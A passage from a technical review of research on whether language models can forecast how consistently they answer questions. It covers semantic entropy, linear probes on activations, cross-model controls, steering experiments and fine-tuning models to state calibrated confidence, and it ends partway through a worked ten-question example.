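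The researchers used pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K question, kept only the answer from each, and trained the adapted model to give that answer immediately after the question. If 30 of the 50 responses gave 72 and the other 20 gave 60, the adapted model would minimize its loss on that question by assigning 72 a probability of 0.6 and 60 a probability of 0.4. The researchers repeated this for all three answer styles. When the original responses included reasoning, the adapted model had to match the resulting answers without writing out any reasoning first.

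They tested the adapted models on 2,000 held-out questions. The error measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answer distribution *P* and the adapted model's distribution *Q*. It equals the adapted model's log loss minus the semantic entropy of the original model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = -\sum_a P(a \mid x)\,\ln Q(a \mid x) - H(P)$$

Suppose the original model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.90 nats. If the adapted model assigns them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, its log loss is 0.99 nats. Subtracting the entropy leaves a divergence of 0.09 nats, which doesn't penalize the adapted model for variation that no forecaster could remove.

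The researchers plotted the 15 results, one for each model and style, against the original models' calibration errors. Models whose answer distributions were easy to learn were also well calibrated, as the theory predicts. The high divergences and high calibration errors came from all five models when they answered with reasoning, and from the 0.5B model when it answered in sentences.

This correlation depends heavily on the contrast between reasoning and the other two styles. Reasoning changes many things at once, so it might raise both errors for separate reasons. The 0.5B model is more informative because it had both errors without reasoning, but it is only one model. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one family of models. A test on trivia questions would be closer to the problem of predicting which facts a model recalls inconsistently.

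The task was also nearly trivial for short answers. The original model already gives a bare answer immediately after the question, so its ordinary output distribution is almost the same as the target. Full-sentence answers are a better test because the answer may come after several other words, and the adapted model then has to use information earlier than the original model normally would.

A model can have a high divergence on this test and still predict its dispersion well. For example, it might correctly forecast that all its reasoning runs will reach the same number without being able to predict which number. The test is stricter than necessary for measuring whether a model can predict its dispersion, because it requires the whole distribution.

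### Using information without being able to report it

If the theory is right, pretraining rewards a network for using information about its consistency when it chooses the next token, but not for putting that information into words. A model could give "Paris" exactly the right probability without any mechanism for writing "I would say Paris 70% of the time". The theory is therefore compatible with Kirchhof and colleagues' finding that models mostly failed to describe the answers they might give.

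The finished network may not compute its consistency. According to the theory, training removes miscalibration when the correction would be easy to learn. That correction would require the network's consistency, but a calibrated model needs no correction, so it may have no use for that number.

A model can also be calibrated by relying on the type of question. Suppose it has learned that its best guess for the death date of an obscure bishop is right about 20% of the time, and it spreads its answers over several dates accordingly. Its consistency on these questions would match its accuracy, but the model would be relying on a learned correlate, the question type, and anyone who recognized that type could predict both.

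The adapted models could have used similar shortcuts. Almost any model may make certain mistakes on a grade-school problem, such as adding two numbers that should be multiplied. An adapter might learn these mistakes from the text of the problem, without using anything specific to the model it adapts. Nakkiran and colleagues compared each adapted model only with its own original. They could have trained one model on another's sampled answers and checked whether it matched them equally well. Binder and colleagues made this kind of comparison for simpler properties and found that most models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

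Even a perfect adapted model would give only one answer at a time, so a researcher would still have to sample it repeatedly or add up token probabilities to find the dispersion of its answers. This would take much less compute than sampling long chains of reasoning, but other researchers have trained models to output their consistency as a number in a single response.

A pretrained model may be unable to predict its own distribution over long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of text that models generate with the models' log loss on human text. The two should be equal in a calibrated model, but in pretrained models the entropy per token rose above the log loss as the text grew longer. On stories and encyclopedia passages, larger models were barely better calibrated than smaller ones. The paper measured the entropy of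 exact texts, not of answers, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that short answers are well calibrated.

Cao and colleagues prove that a model with an accurate predictor of the entropy of the remaining text could correct this error without increasing its log loss. They assume that such a predictor can be trained, and leave open how accurately a large network could predict this entropy. If pretraining makes every easy correction, as Nakkiran and colleagues assume, then the fact that the error persists suggests that pretrained models can't easily predict this entropy.

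## Reading dispersion from a model's internal activations

In June 2024, Kossen and colleagues showed that a probe can often predict from a model's activations whether its answers to a question will vary, before the model writes any of them. Most of the later studies with the best controls tested predictions of whether the answer will be correct instead, so they provide only indirect evidence about dispersion.

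### How a linear probe works

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. In Llama 2 7B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. If there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 1 and the probability would be 0.73.

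Researchers start from labelled examples and choose the probe's weights so that it gives high probabilities to examples with the property and low ones to the rest. They usually penalize large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit chance patterns in its training examples. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Researchers then test the probe on new examples.

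Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might compute dispersion itself, whereas a weighted sum of activations can succeed only if the network has already computed something close to it. However, the probe may be reading a learned correlate of dispersion, such as the topic of the question.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues labeled each question by sampling ten answers at temperature 1, grouping them by meaning and computing the semantic entropy. This labeling doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They also had the model write one answer by always choosing the most likely token, and saved the activations from that run.

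Their probes predict only whether the entropy is high or low. The threshold between the two groups minimizes the sum of squared distances between each entropy and its group's average. For five questions with entropies of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1.6 and 2.0 nats, a threshold between 0.4 and 1.6 gives a sum of 0.16, while one between 0.2 and 0.4 gives 1.41. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses the median as the threshold instead, which makes the two groups equal in size.

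The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer at each of two positions, the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. Only the probes on the question's last token make forecasts, because by the end of the answer the model has already processed what it wrote.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen high-entropy question a higher score than a randomly chosen low-entropy one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. If a probe gives three high-entropy questions scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two low-entropy questions scores of 0.5 and 0.2, it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.83.

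For short answers, probes at the end of the answer reached AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the question set, and probes on later layers generally did better. Probes at the end of the question, which need only a single forward pass and no generated text, scored slightly lower.

The method also worked when Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B answered in full sentences, although it more often worked best on activations from the middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mainly serve to predict the next token, which in a full sentence often has little to do with how uncertain the answer is.

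The probe ranks questions by how likely they are to have high entropy, but it doesn't identify the competing answers or their shares. In *Beyond Tokens*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small nonlinear network to predict something more specific, the share of a model's samples that express the same meaning as a given sentence. The network reads the activations produced while the model processes that sentence, so it must be given an answer before it can estimate that answer's frequency.

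### Yes-or-no questions and added context

A probe can succeed by using a learned correlate of entropy, such as question type. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, probes on Llama 2 7B did very well even in the earliest layers, where the network has done little processing. Kossen and colleagues traced this to the set's many yes-or-no questions, which are easy to recognize from the text and tend to have low entropy because they allow few distinct answers.

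To check for such shortcuts, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe was not trained on prompts with passages.

This result rules out a probe that responds only to the question's topic or form, since neither had changed. The probe could still be responding to something an outsider could also use, because anyone who saw the passage would expect more consistent answers. The test also isn't evidence about forecasts made before answering, because the probe used activations from the end of the answer.

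The researchers also tested the probes on unfamiliar tasks, training them on three question sets and testing them on the fourth. They measured how well high predicted entropy identified wrong answers, and compared this with probes trained directly on correctness. On familiar tasks, the two kinds of probe did about equally well on average. On unfamiliar tasks, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 8 to 11 points for short answers and by 2 to 6 points for long ones. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

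Kossen and colleagues give two possible reasons why entropy probes transfer better than correctness probes. Entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it, so the activations may encode entropy more directly. Alternatively, correctness probes may learn which topics a model is bad at, which helps little on new topics. Neither reason requires the entropy signal to be specific to one model. A general signal of how obscure a question is would also transfer well.

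### Predicting correctness from the question alone

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) added a control based on the question text. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, predicting whether each model's answer at temperature 0 would be right. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of the questions it answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. They scored each new question by how far its activations lie along that direction.

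They compared this with an "assessor", a classifier trained on the same model's results. The assessor's only input is an embedding of the question (a list of numbers summarizing its meaning) produced by a separate OpenAI model. They also asked each model to state its confidence. They trained all the directions and assessors on TriviaQA. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Direction in activations | Assessor | Stated confidence |
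|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the assessor, which had no access to the model's activations, did slightly better than the direction. The direction did better only on other kinds of questions, and on GSM8K it was close to chance. Directions trained on GSM8K predicted success on it reasonably well, so the activations contain relevant information, but along a different direction from the one that works for trivia.

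The comparison is too weak to support Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' conclusion that the activations hold a signal about the model's own competence that the question's meaning doesn't contain. The assessor may have failed on new topics because OpenAI's embeddings transfer badly, and another language model's activations might have transferred just as well as the model's own.

The extreme cases suggest that the score depends heavily on fame. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. When models replied "I don't know", the question usually had a very low score. The researchers took this as a sign that the direction also measures confidence, although they had counted such replies as wrong when they computed the direction.

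### Difficulty for people and for the model

Activations encode general difficulty especially well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on competition mathematics problems for which they had both students' and models' results. The probes for the models' results were trained to predict the success rate, the share of repeated samples that were correct. This is closer to dispersion than a single right-or-wrong label, but it isn't the same, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer and one that gives a different wrong answer each time both have a success rate of zero.

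The table shows rank correlations between actual values and values predicted before the model writes anything. The last row is for a classifier that is given only the words in the problem.

| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
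| Model's success rate, words only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The probes predicted how difficult the problems were for students much better than they predicted the model's own success. Some of this gap is probably due to noise, since the researchers drew only five samples per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, though they drew 50 from the Qwen models. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, but it compares human ratings on one set of problems with model-based ratings on another.

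The success rate also became harder to predict as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. This may be because part of the outcome depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet, but it could also be because more problems had near-perfect success rates, leaving less variation to predict.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether question difficulty explains the predictive advantage of activations, again with correctness as the target. Adding features of the question to the baseline removed most of that advantage across questions, though activations still helped distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question. The first result is more relevant to forecasting dispersion, which also has to work across questions.

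### Probes on other models' activations

In *Masked by Consensus* (April 2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues applied the cross-model control. They trained probes to predict whether a model such as Llama 3.1 8B would answer a question correctly. One probe used Llama's own activations at the end of the question, and others used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B or an embedding model for the same question. If Llama has privileged access to whether it will answer correctly, the probe on its own activations should predict this better than the others.

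On the full test sets, probes generally predicted a model's success no better from its own activations than from another model's. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on Gemma's activations could predict Llama's success fairly well by detecting signs of Gemma's. To remove this shortcut, the researchers trained the probes on all questions but also scored them on only those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

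The table shows how much higher the AUROC was for the probe on the model's own activations than for the best probe on another language model's activations. Each figure is an average over layers and, in the factual columns, over three question sets. The figures include Qwen3-32B, a larger model the researchers added as a check.

| Model being predicted | Factual, all questions | Factual, models disagree | MATH, models disagree |
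|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.019 | +0.027 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.003 | +0.023 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.009 |

For factual questions, an advantage appeared for every model when the test was limited to disagreements. In the main experiment with the three smaller models, the advantage was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and question set. It was absent in the early layers and grew between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it depends on whether the model retrieves a particular fact.

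There was no advantage for mathematics. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, probes on other models were usually better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a math problem's structure determines its difficulty, and that any capable model can represent this structure.

The factual advantage is small. The paper also expresses each advantage as a share of the distance to a perfect score, and these shares imply that the probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.57 in cases where the models disagreed, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

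The test also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. If Gemma was right and Llama wrong, any sign of success in Gemma's activations is misleading about Llama. Part of the gap may therefore come from information in Gemma's activations about Gemma's own success. That information would still be specific to one model, but it would make Llama's advantage look larger than it is.

Another control kept only the names and nouns from each question. Probes on the model's activations for this reduced text recovered 54 to 75% of the above-chance performance on the factual sets. Much of the signal therefore comes from how familiar the people and things in a question are, which can differ between models but is largely shared.

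### Cross-model evidence on dispersion

No published study seems to have made this comparison for semantic entropy. It would require training probes on several models' activations to predict one model's entropy, then scoring them on questions that this model answers consistently and the others don't, or the reverse.

The closest experiment concerns single tokens. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations of small models to predict the entropy of a larger model's next token. The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so they also trained probes on tokens for which the small model's entropy fell within a narrow range. In the easiest version, the probes distinguished tokens where the large model's entropy was near zero from tokens where it was close to the small model's, with AUROCs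 above 0.9.

One model's activations can thus reveal a good deal about when another model will be uncertain. But the large and small models came from the same family and had the same training data. The study also didn't train a probe on the large model's own activations, so it can't show whether they would have revealed more.

The entropy of the first answer token is a simpler baseline for dispersion, and computing it takes one forward pass and access to the model's output probabilities. Kossen and colleagues don't list it among their baselines. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used it with three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They compared errors that a model repeated in at least four of five further samples with errors that it repeated in at most two.

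The probe, which read activations at the last token of the prompt, flagged the inconsistent errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than the consistent ones, but the entropy of the answer's first token separated the two groups better. The probe was trained to predict whether any of six answers would be correct, so one trained on dispersion might have done better. The short answers also favoured the entropy measure, since the first token of a name often determines the rest.

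### Present in the network or used by it

The prompt, the weights and the sampling settings determine the answer distribution, so information about dispersion is always present in a trivial sense. A successful linear probe also shows that a weighted sum of one layer's activations tracks dispersion, and later layers could compute the same sum.

A probe that reads dispersion from a model's activations doesn't show that the model itself uses that information. Researchers fit the probe's weights using thousands of sampled answers, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to those weights. Similarly, tree rings carry information about a tree's age that the tree doesn't use. Probes are enough to establish that a model has access to the information if access only means that the information can be extracted. If access means that the model can act on the information or report it, we need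 evidence that the model's own later computation uses it.

Researchers look for such evidence by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and observing how the output changes. Asvin G. and Lindsey did this in Llama 3.1 70B, where they could easily decode the entropy of the next token from the activations. Steering toward the patterns for high or low entropy barely changed the entropy of the output, but steering toward the patterns for a surprising previous token did change it. The model therefore seems to make little use of the entropy patterns when choosing the next token, although some other computation might use them.

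There is better evidence that models use a confidence signal when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B between activation patterns for high and low confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. But the paper defined confidence as the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The steering vector may therefore push the model directly toward or away from abstaining, as well as changing any uncertainty estimate the model uses.

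Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a property is often not the best for changing it. For truthfulness, they compared the best probe direction with the plain difference between the two groups' average activations. When both disturbed unrelated text equally, the probe direction had 21 to 64% as much effect on the model's answers as the plain difference. A probe can gain accuracy from activations that vary with a property but have little influence on behaviour.

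They also steered the three models toward "unknown", using the difference between questions with no correct answer among six attempts and the rest. This turned many inconsistent errors into abstentions and few consistent ones:

| Model | Rise in abstention, inconsistent errors | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 points | 5 points | 7 points |
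| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 points | 2 points | 1 point |

This could happen without the model taking its own dispersion into account. When several answers have similar probabilities, a small push to the activations is enough to change which one is most likely, whether or not the network represents how close they are. Random pushes also affected the inconsistent errors more than the consistent ones. Because the models abstained on most questions to begin with, the "unknown" direction mainly separates questions a model declines from those it gets right.

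A model's activations can also contain information that doesn't appear in what the model says about itself. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that, on birth years, models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.75 for the direction in the same models' activations. The direction had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to thousands of labelled answers, while the models had no training in stating their confidence.

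## Training models to state how consistently they would answer

Several groups of researchers have trained models to state how reliable their answers are. They sample a model many times on each of several thousand questions, compute a frequency from the samples, and fine-tune the model to give that frequency in one response. The sampling takes a lot of compute but happens only once. A single number should also be easier to learn than the full summaries of possible answers that Kirchhof and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3 8B.

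The frequency may be the share of samples that agree or the share that are correct. Most of these studies use correctness at some stage, because their purpose is to warn users about errors rather than to forecast the model's answers.

### Predicting success before answering

An early version of the recipe comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". For a predicted probability *p*, the loss on these copies is:

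$$-20 \ln p - 10 \ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when *p* is 2/3, the model's success rate on that question. The researchers added an extra output to the network and read the prediction from it at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They also tried having the model write a percentage, hoping this would carry over better to new kinds of question, but early experiments showed no major gain.

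On new trivia questions, a model with 52 billion parameters separated those it usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86. When the task was to guess the last word of a passage, its AUROC was only 0.61, but this rose to 0.85 when the training included that task. The predictions also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, the predicted chance of success rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer.

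A model can have a high success rate even when its answers vary widely. The paper credits the researcher Owain Evans with an example in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. There are 74 such numbers, so a model that picks uniformly at random from 1 to 100 is right 74% of the time, even though its answers have the highest possible entropy for that range, about 6.6 bits.

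Kadavath and colleagues also asked whether the predictions reflected the model's own knowledge or only the difficulty of the questions. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different pretraining data, and trained each on both models' labels. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model making the prediction | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
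| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted A's success as well as A did, while A was slightly worse than B at predicting B's success. Most of the skill evidently doesn't depend on which network makes the prediction. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models without such training. Five models predicted their own and one another's correctness, and self-prediction had no systematic advantage.

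This problem affects any use of the recipe to test whether a model has access to its own output distribution. Researchers compute the labels outside the model, and training rewards any way of predicting them correctly. A different model, or a classifier that reads only the question, could learn from the same labels.

### Uncertainty Distillation

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, train a model to write its confidence in words. In their main experiments, the procedure has five steps:

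1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions.
2. Merge answers that differ only in form, such as punctuation, and compute each answer's share of the samples.
3. Using the known correct answers, fit a curve that converts an answer's share into its chance of being right. The curve can rise or stay flat as the share increases, but never fall.
4. Convert that chance into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
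5. Fine-tune the model to give sampled answers followed by the matching phrases.

The training examples include at most one wrong answer per question, because wrong answers teach the model to be wrong as well as to be unsure. In a smaller model, raising the number of wrong answers from zero to three increased the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.72 to 0.76 but lowered accuracy from 53% to 45%.

The trained models separated right from wrong answers better than a method that draws 20 samples and groups them by meaning. For Llama 3.2 3B on questions about social situations, the AUROC was 0.78 for the trained model and 0.60 for sampling. A model that had learned only to predict its own consistency would be unlikely to do better than measuring it directly. The advantage may come partly from the training examples, which also contained information about which answers were correct, and from the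 trained model writing out its reasoning and answer before rating them. The researchers also sorted the sampling scores into five categories, which may have made them less accurate.

### When consistency and correctness differ

Suppose that, on each question in a set, a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The common answer is right on 60% of the questions. After the third step above, the training label for the common answer is 60%, and a model that learns the labels perfectly will output 60%. The table compares this with a model that outputs how often it actually gives the answer.

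| Stated number | Error as a forecast of the model's own frequency | Mean squared error as an estimate of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 points | 0.33 |
| 60% | 30 points | 0.24 |

Recalibration makes the number a better estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, but a worse estimate of how often the model would give it. Someone who read the 60% as the model's consistency would calculate an entropy of 0.97 bits for the two answers, when the actual entropy is 0.47 bits.

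Consistency may still be recoverable from the label. If each level of consistency had a different accuracy, anyone with the curve could convert a 60% label back to a 90% share. But if answers with a 70% share were also right 60% of the time, both kinds of answer would get the same label. The curve is also reliable only for questions like those used to fit it.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of recalibration by training GPT-4.1-mini to state a numeric confidence. The training target was either the raw consistency of the model's samples or that consistency converted to accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with the raw targets and 0.04 with the converted ones. The AUROC barely changed (0.79 and 0.76),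 as expected if the conversion mostly rescales the same signal.

By contrast, when Hager and colleagues skipped recalibration for Llama on the social questions, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.68. Their use of five confidence phrases may explain the difference. If most answers have shares above 80%, nearly all of them get the label "very high confidence" unless recalibration spreads them out.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested more directly whether a model can learn to predict its own consistency. They trained it to look at two questions and, before answering either, pick the one on which its sampled answers had been more consistent. GPT-4.1-mini's chance of picking correctly rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by an average of 0.07 on three sets of questions unlike those in training.

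However, training the model to make these comparisons did not improve its numeric confidence, or vice versa. If training had taught the model to report one internal estimate of its consistency, learning either task should have helped with the other. Training on both tasks together improved both in GPT-4.1-mini, but it left Llama 3.1 70B slightly worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did.

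### A model that learned to say 95%

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested the recipe on Google's Gemma 3 4B, with the method and success criteria preregistered. Before training, the model expressed near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers to trivia questions.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, counted the correct ones, and converted the count into a target confidence between 5% (none correct) and 95% (all correct). Cacioli then kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. Most of these had a target of 95%, so the model could reduce its loss by writing 95% for every question. After training, it expressed near-maximum confidence 98.4% of the time, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to chance.

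Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the preregistered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A copy trained with the same targets randomly reassigned to other questions scored 0.501, so practice in writing percentages can't explain the gain. But the model now wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% when it wrote 95%. The targets were similarly split, with all ten samples correct for 963 questions, none for 729, and some for the other 308. The model's accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%.

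The paper describes its targets as self-consistency, but it computes them by counting correct samples, which requires an answer key. The targets therefore measure how often the model is correct rather than how often its answers agree. When Gemma consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question, the target is 5%, the same as when its wrong answers vary widely.

Cacioli acknowledges that the model may have learned surface features of questions it always or never gets right. A classifier trained on the text of the same 2,000 questions would have tested this. The model's activations already contained relevant information before the fine-tuning, since a linear probe at the end of the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.84. The fine-tuning may therefore have taught Gemma to express that information, but the experiment doesn't rule out that Gemma learned surface features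 of the questions instead.

### Consistency learned from correctness labels

Models trained to predict their correctness can still produce forecasts that track their consistency. Yax and colleagues had models predict the probability they would give to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. This format allowed the researchers to calculate both correctness and consistency exactly from the probabilities a model gave to the options. They measured consistency on an entropy-based scale from 0, where all options are equally likely, to 1, where the model always picks the same one.

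On medical topics absent from its training examples, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. It often predicted success on questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its predictions correlated at 0.84 with consistency and at 0.99 with accuracy.

The researchers distinguish "first-person" metacognition, in which a model reads its own internal state, from "third-person" metacognition, in which it learns from its record as an observer would. The predictions began to track consistency early in training. They still did when the researchers read them from the middle of the network, so the tracking doesn't seem to depend on the final answer probabilities. But the researchers didn't train one model on another's labels, so they can't rule out that the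 predictions partly reflect how hard a question would be for any similar model.

### Labels based on agreement alone

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) based the labels only on how consistent a model's answers were. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and, for each answer, calculated the share of the others that did not contradict it. Another model then added a matching phrase to the answer, such as "likely" for a share of 55 to 70% or "very likely" for 80 to 90%. In the example above, the common answer would get "very likely" whether or not it was right.

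After fine-tuning on these examples, three models scored between 0.71 and 0.79 on Yona and colleagues' measure, which compares wording with consistency, up from about 0.52. The gains carried over to two other sets of questions. Fine-tuning barely changed the answer distribution of OLMo2 13B, the model checked for this, so the labels still described it afterwards. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, by contrast, self-prediction training shifted the behaviour the models were learning to predict.

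The phrase often came first, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed Anything Else", so the model had to express its confidence before naming anyone. For OLMo2 13B, this worked better than putting the phrase after the answer (0.78 against 0.73). But a phrase that comes first can also influence the answer. After writing "It is almost impossible that", a model may pick an unlikely name to match. The training examples included rare answers with such phrases, and after training, OLMo2 13B described about a third of its own answers as impossible.

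These labels match the model's own answer frequencies more closely than correctness labels do, but a comparison with an outside predictor is still necessary.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues reward a model when its stated confidence in each sentence matches the consistency of its samples. They also reward correct answers and confidence that matches accuracy. The two confidence rewards can conflict. In the earlier example, one favours saying 90% and the other 60%. The model also predicts how well its stated confidence will match its consistency, and training gives extra weight to well-matched responses for which this prediction is accurate. The paper reports improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning.

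### Changing the report or the behaviour

A model's reports can also come to match its behaviour because the behaviour changes. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a method that can train either one to match the other. Suppose a model says "heads" in 90% of its coin flips but reports a rate of 50%. Explanation training would move the report toward 90%, while behaviour training would move the flips toward 50%. Either could produce perfect agreement, but only explanation training would teach the model to describe what it already did.

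In their coin experiment, a model learned to write sequences of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 coins it also learned to state that probability, and for the other 50 it saw only flips. Explanation training then used 40 of those 50 coins and rewarded the model for stating a probability that made its own flips likely. For seven heads and three tails, the reward is:

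$$7 \ln p + 3 \ln(1-p)$$

A stated probability of 0.7 earns a reward of −6.1, the highest of any value, while 0.5 earns −6.9. The reward is therefore highest when the stated probability equals how often the model gives that answer, and calculating it doesn't require an answer key.

The researchers scored the reports by *R*², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for always giving the average. *R*² against the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins and was 0.64 on the 10 coins left out of explanation training. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the 40 coins did about as well on those 10 (0.62).

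A coin's name gives no clue to its bias, so a predictor with only the question could not have succeeded on the 10 coins. The result is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than success on trivia, where a question's obscurity is a clue. But an outsider with the flips from the training data could calculate each bias, and the model may have stored it as a fact about the coin rather than working it out from its current output distribution. The reports fitted the true biases (0.63) and the model's own flips almost equally well. Each sequence of flips was also a single response, and Jang and colleagues had found that models match a target distribution much better within one response than across separate calls.

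Pres and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B write rules about which requests it would refuse. Another model used each rule to write requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Llama refused 36% of these requests before explanation training and 92% after it. Behaviour training, which trained Llama to respond in line with its rules, cut the success rate of harmful requests on a safety test from 15% to 0.5% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

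A model rewarded only for agreement could refuse everything and say so, or state a rule as vague as "be safe". The researchers needed additional rewards and carefully structured prompts to prevent this. Similarly, a model rewarded only for correctly reporting the dispersion of its answers could always give the same answer and report a consistency of 100%.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses the consistency and correctness of sampled answers to reshape the model's answer distribution, and does not train the model to state its confidence. If such training lowered the most common answer's share in the earlier example from 90% to 60%, and that answer remained the most common, a report of 60% would match both the model's consistency and its accuracy.

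## What would distinguish access from a learned correlate

A model trained on thousands of its own answer frequencies may accurately predict how consistently it will answer new questions. This is weak evidence that it has access to its answer distribution, because it may be able to do this just by judging how hard each question is.

### Ten questions and two models

Suppose models A and B answer the same ten questions, and their answers have the same entropy on each of the first eight. The last two questions are about different bishops, whose biographies appeared only in A's training data for question 9 and only in B's for question 10. The table lists the entropy of each model's answers in bits. The average of the two models' entropies represents what an outsider could estimate from the difficulty of each question.

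| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

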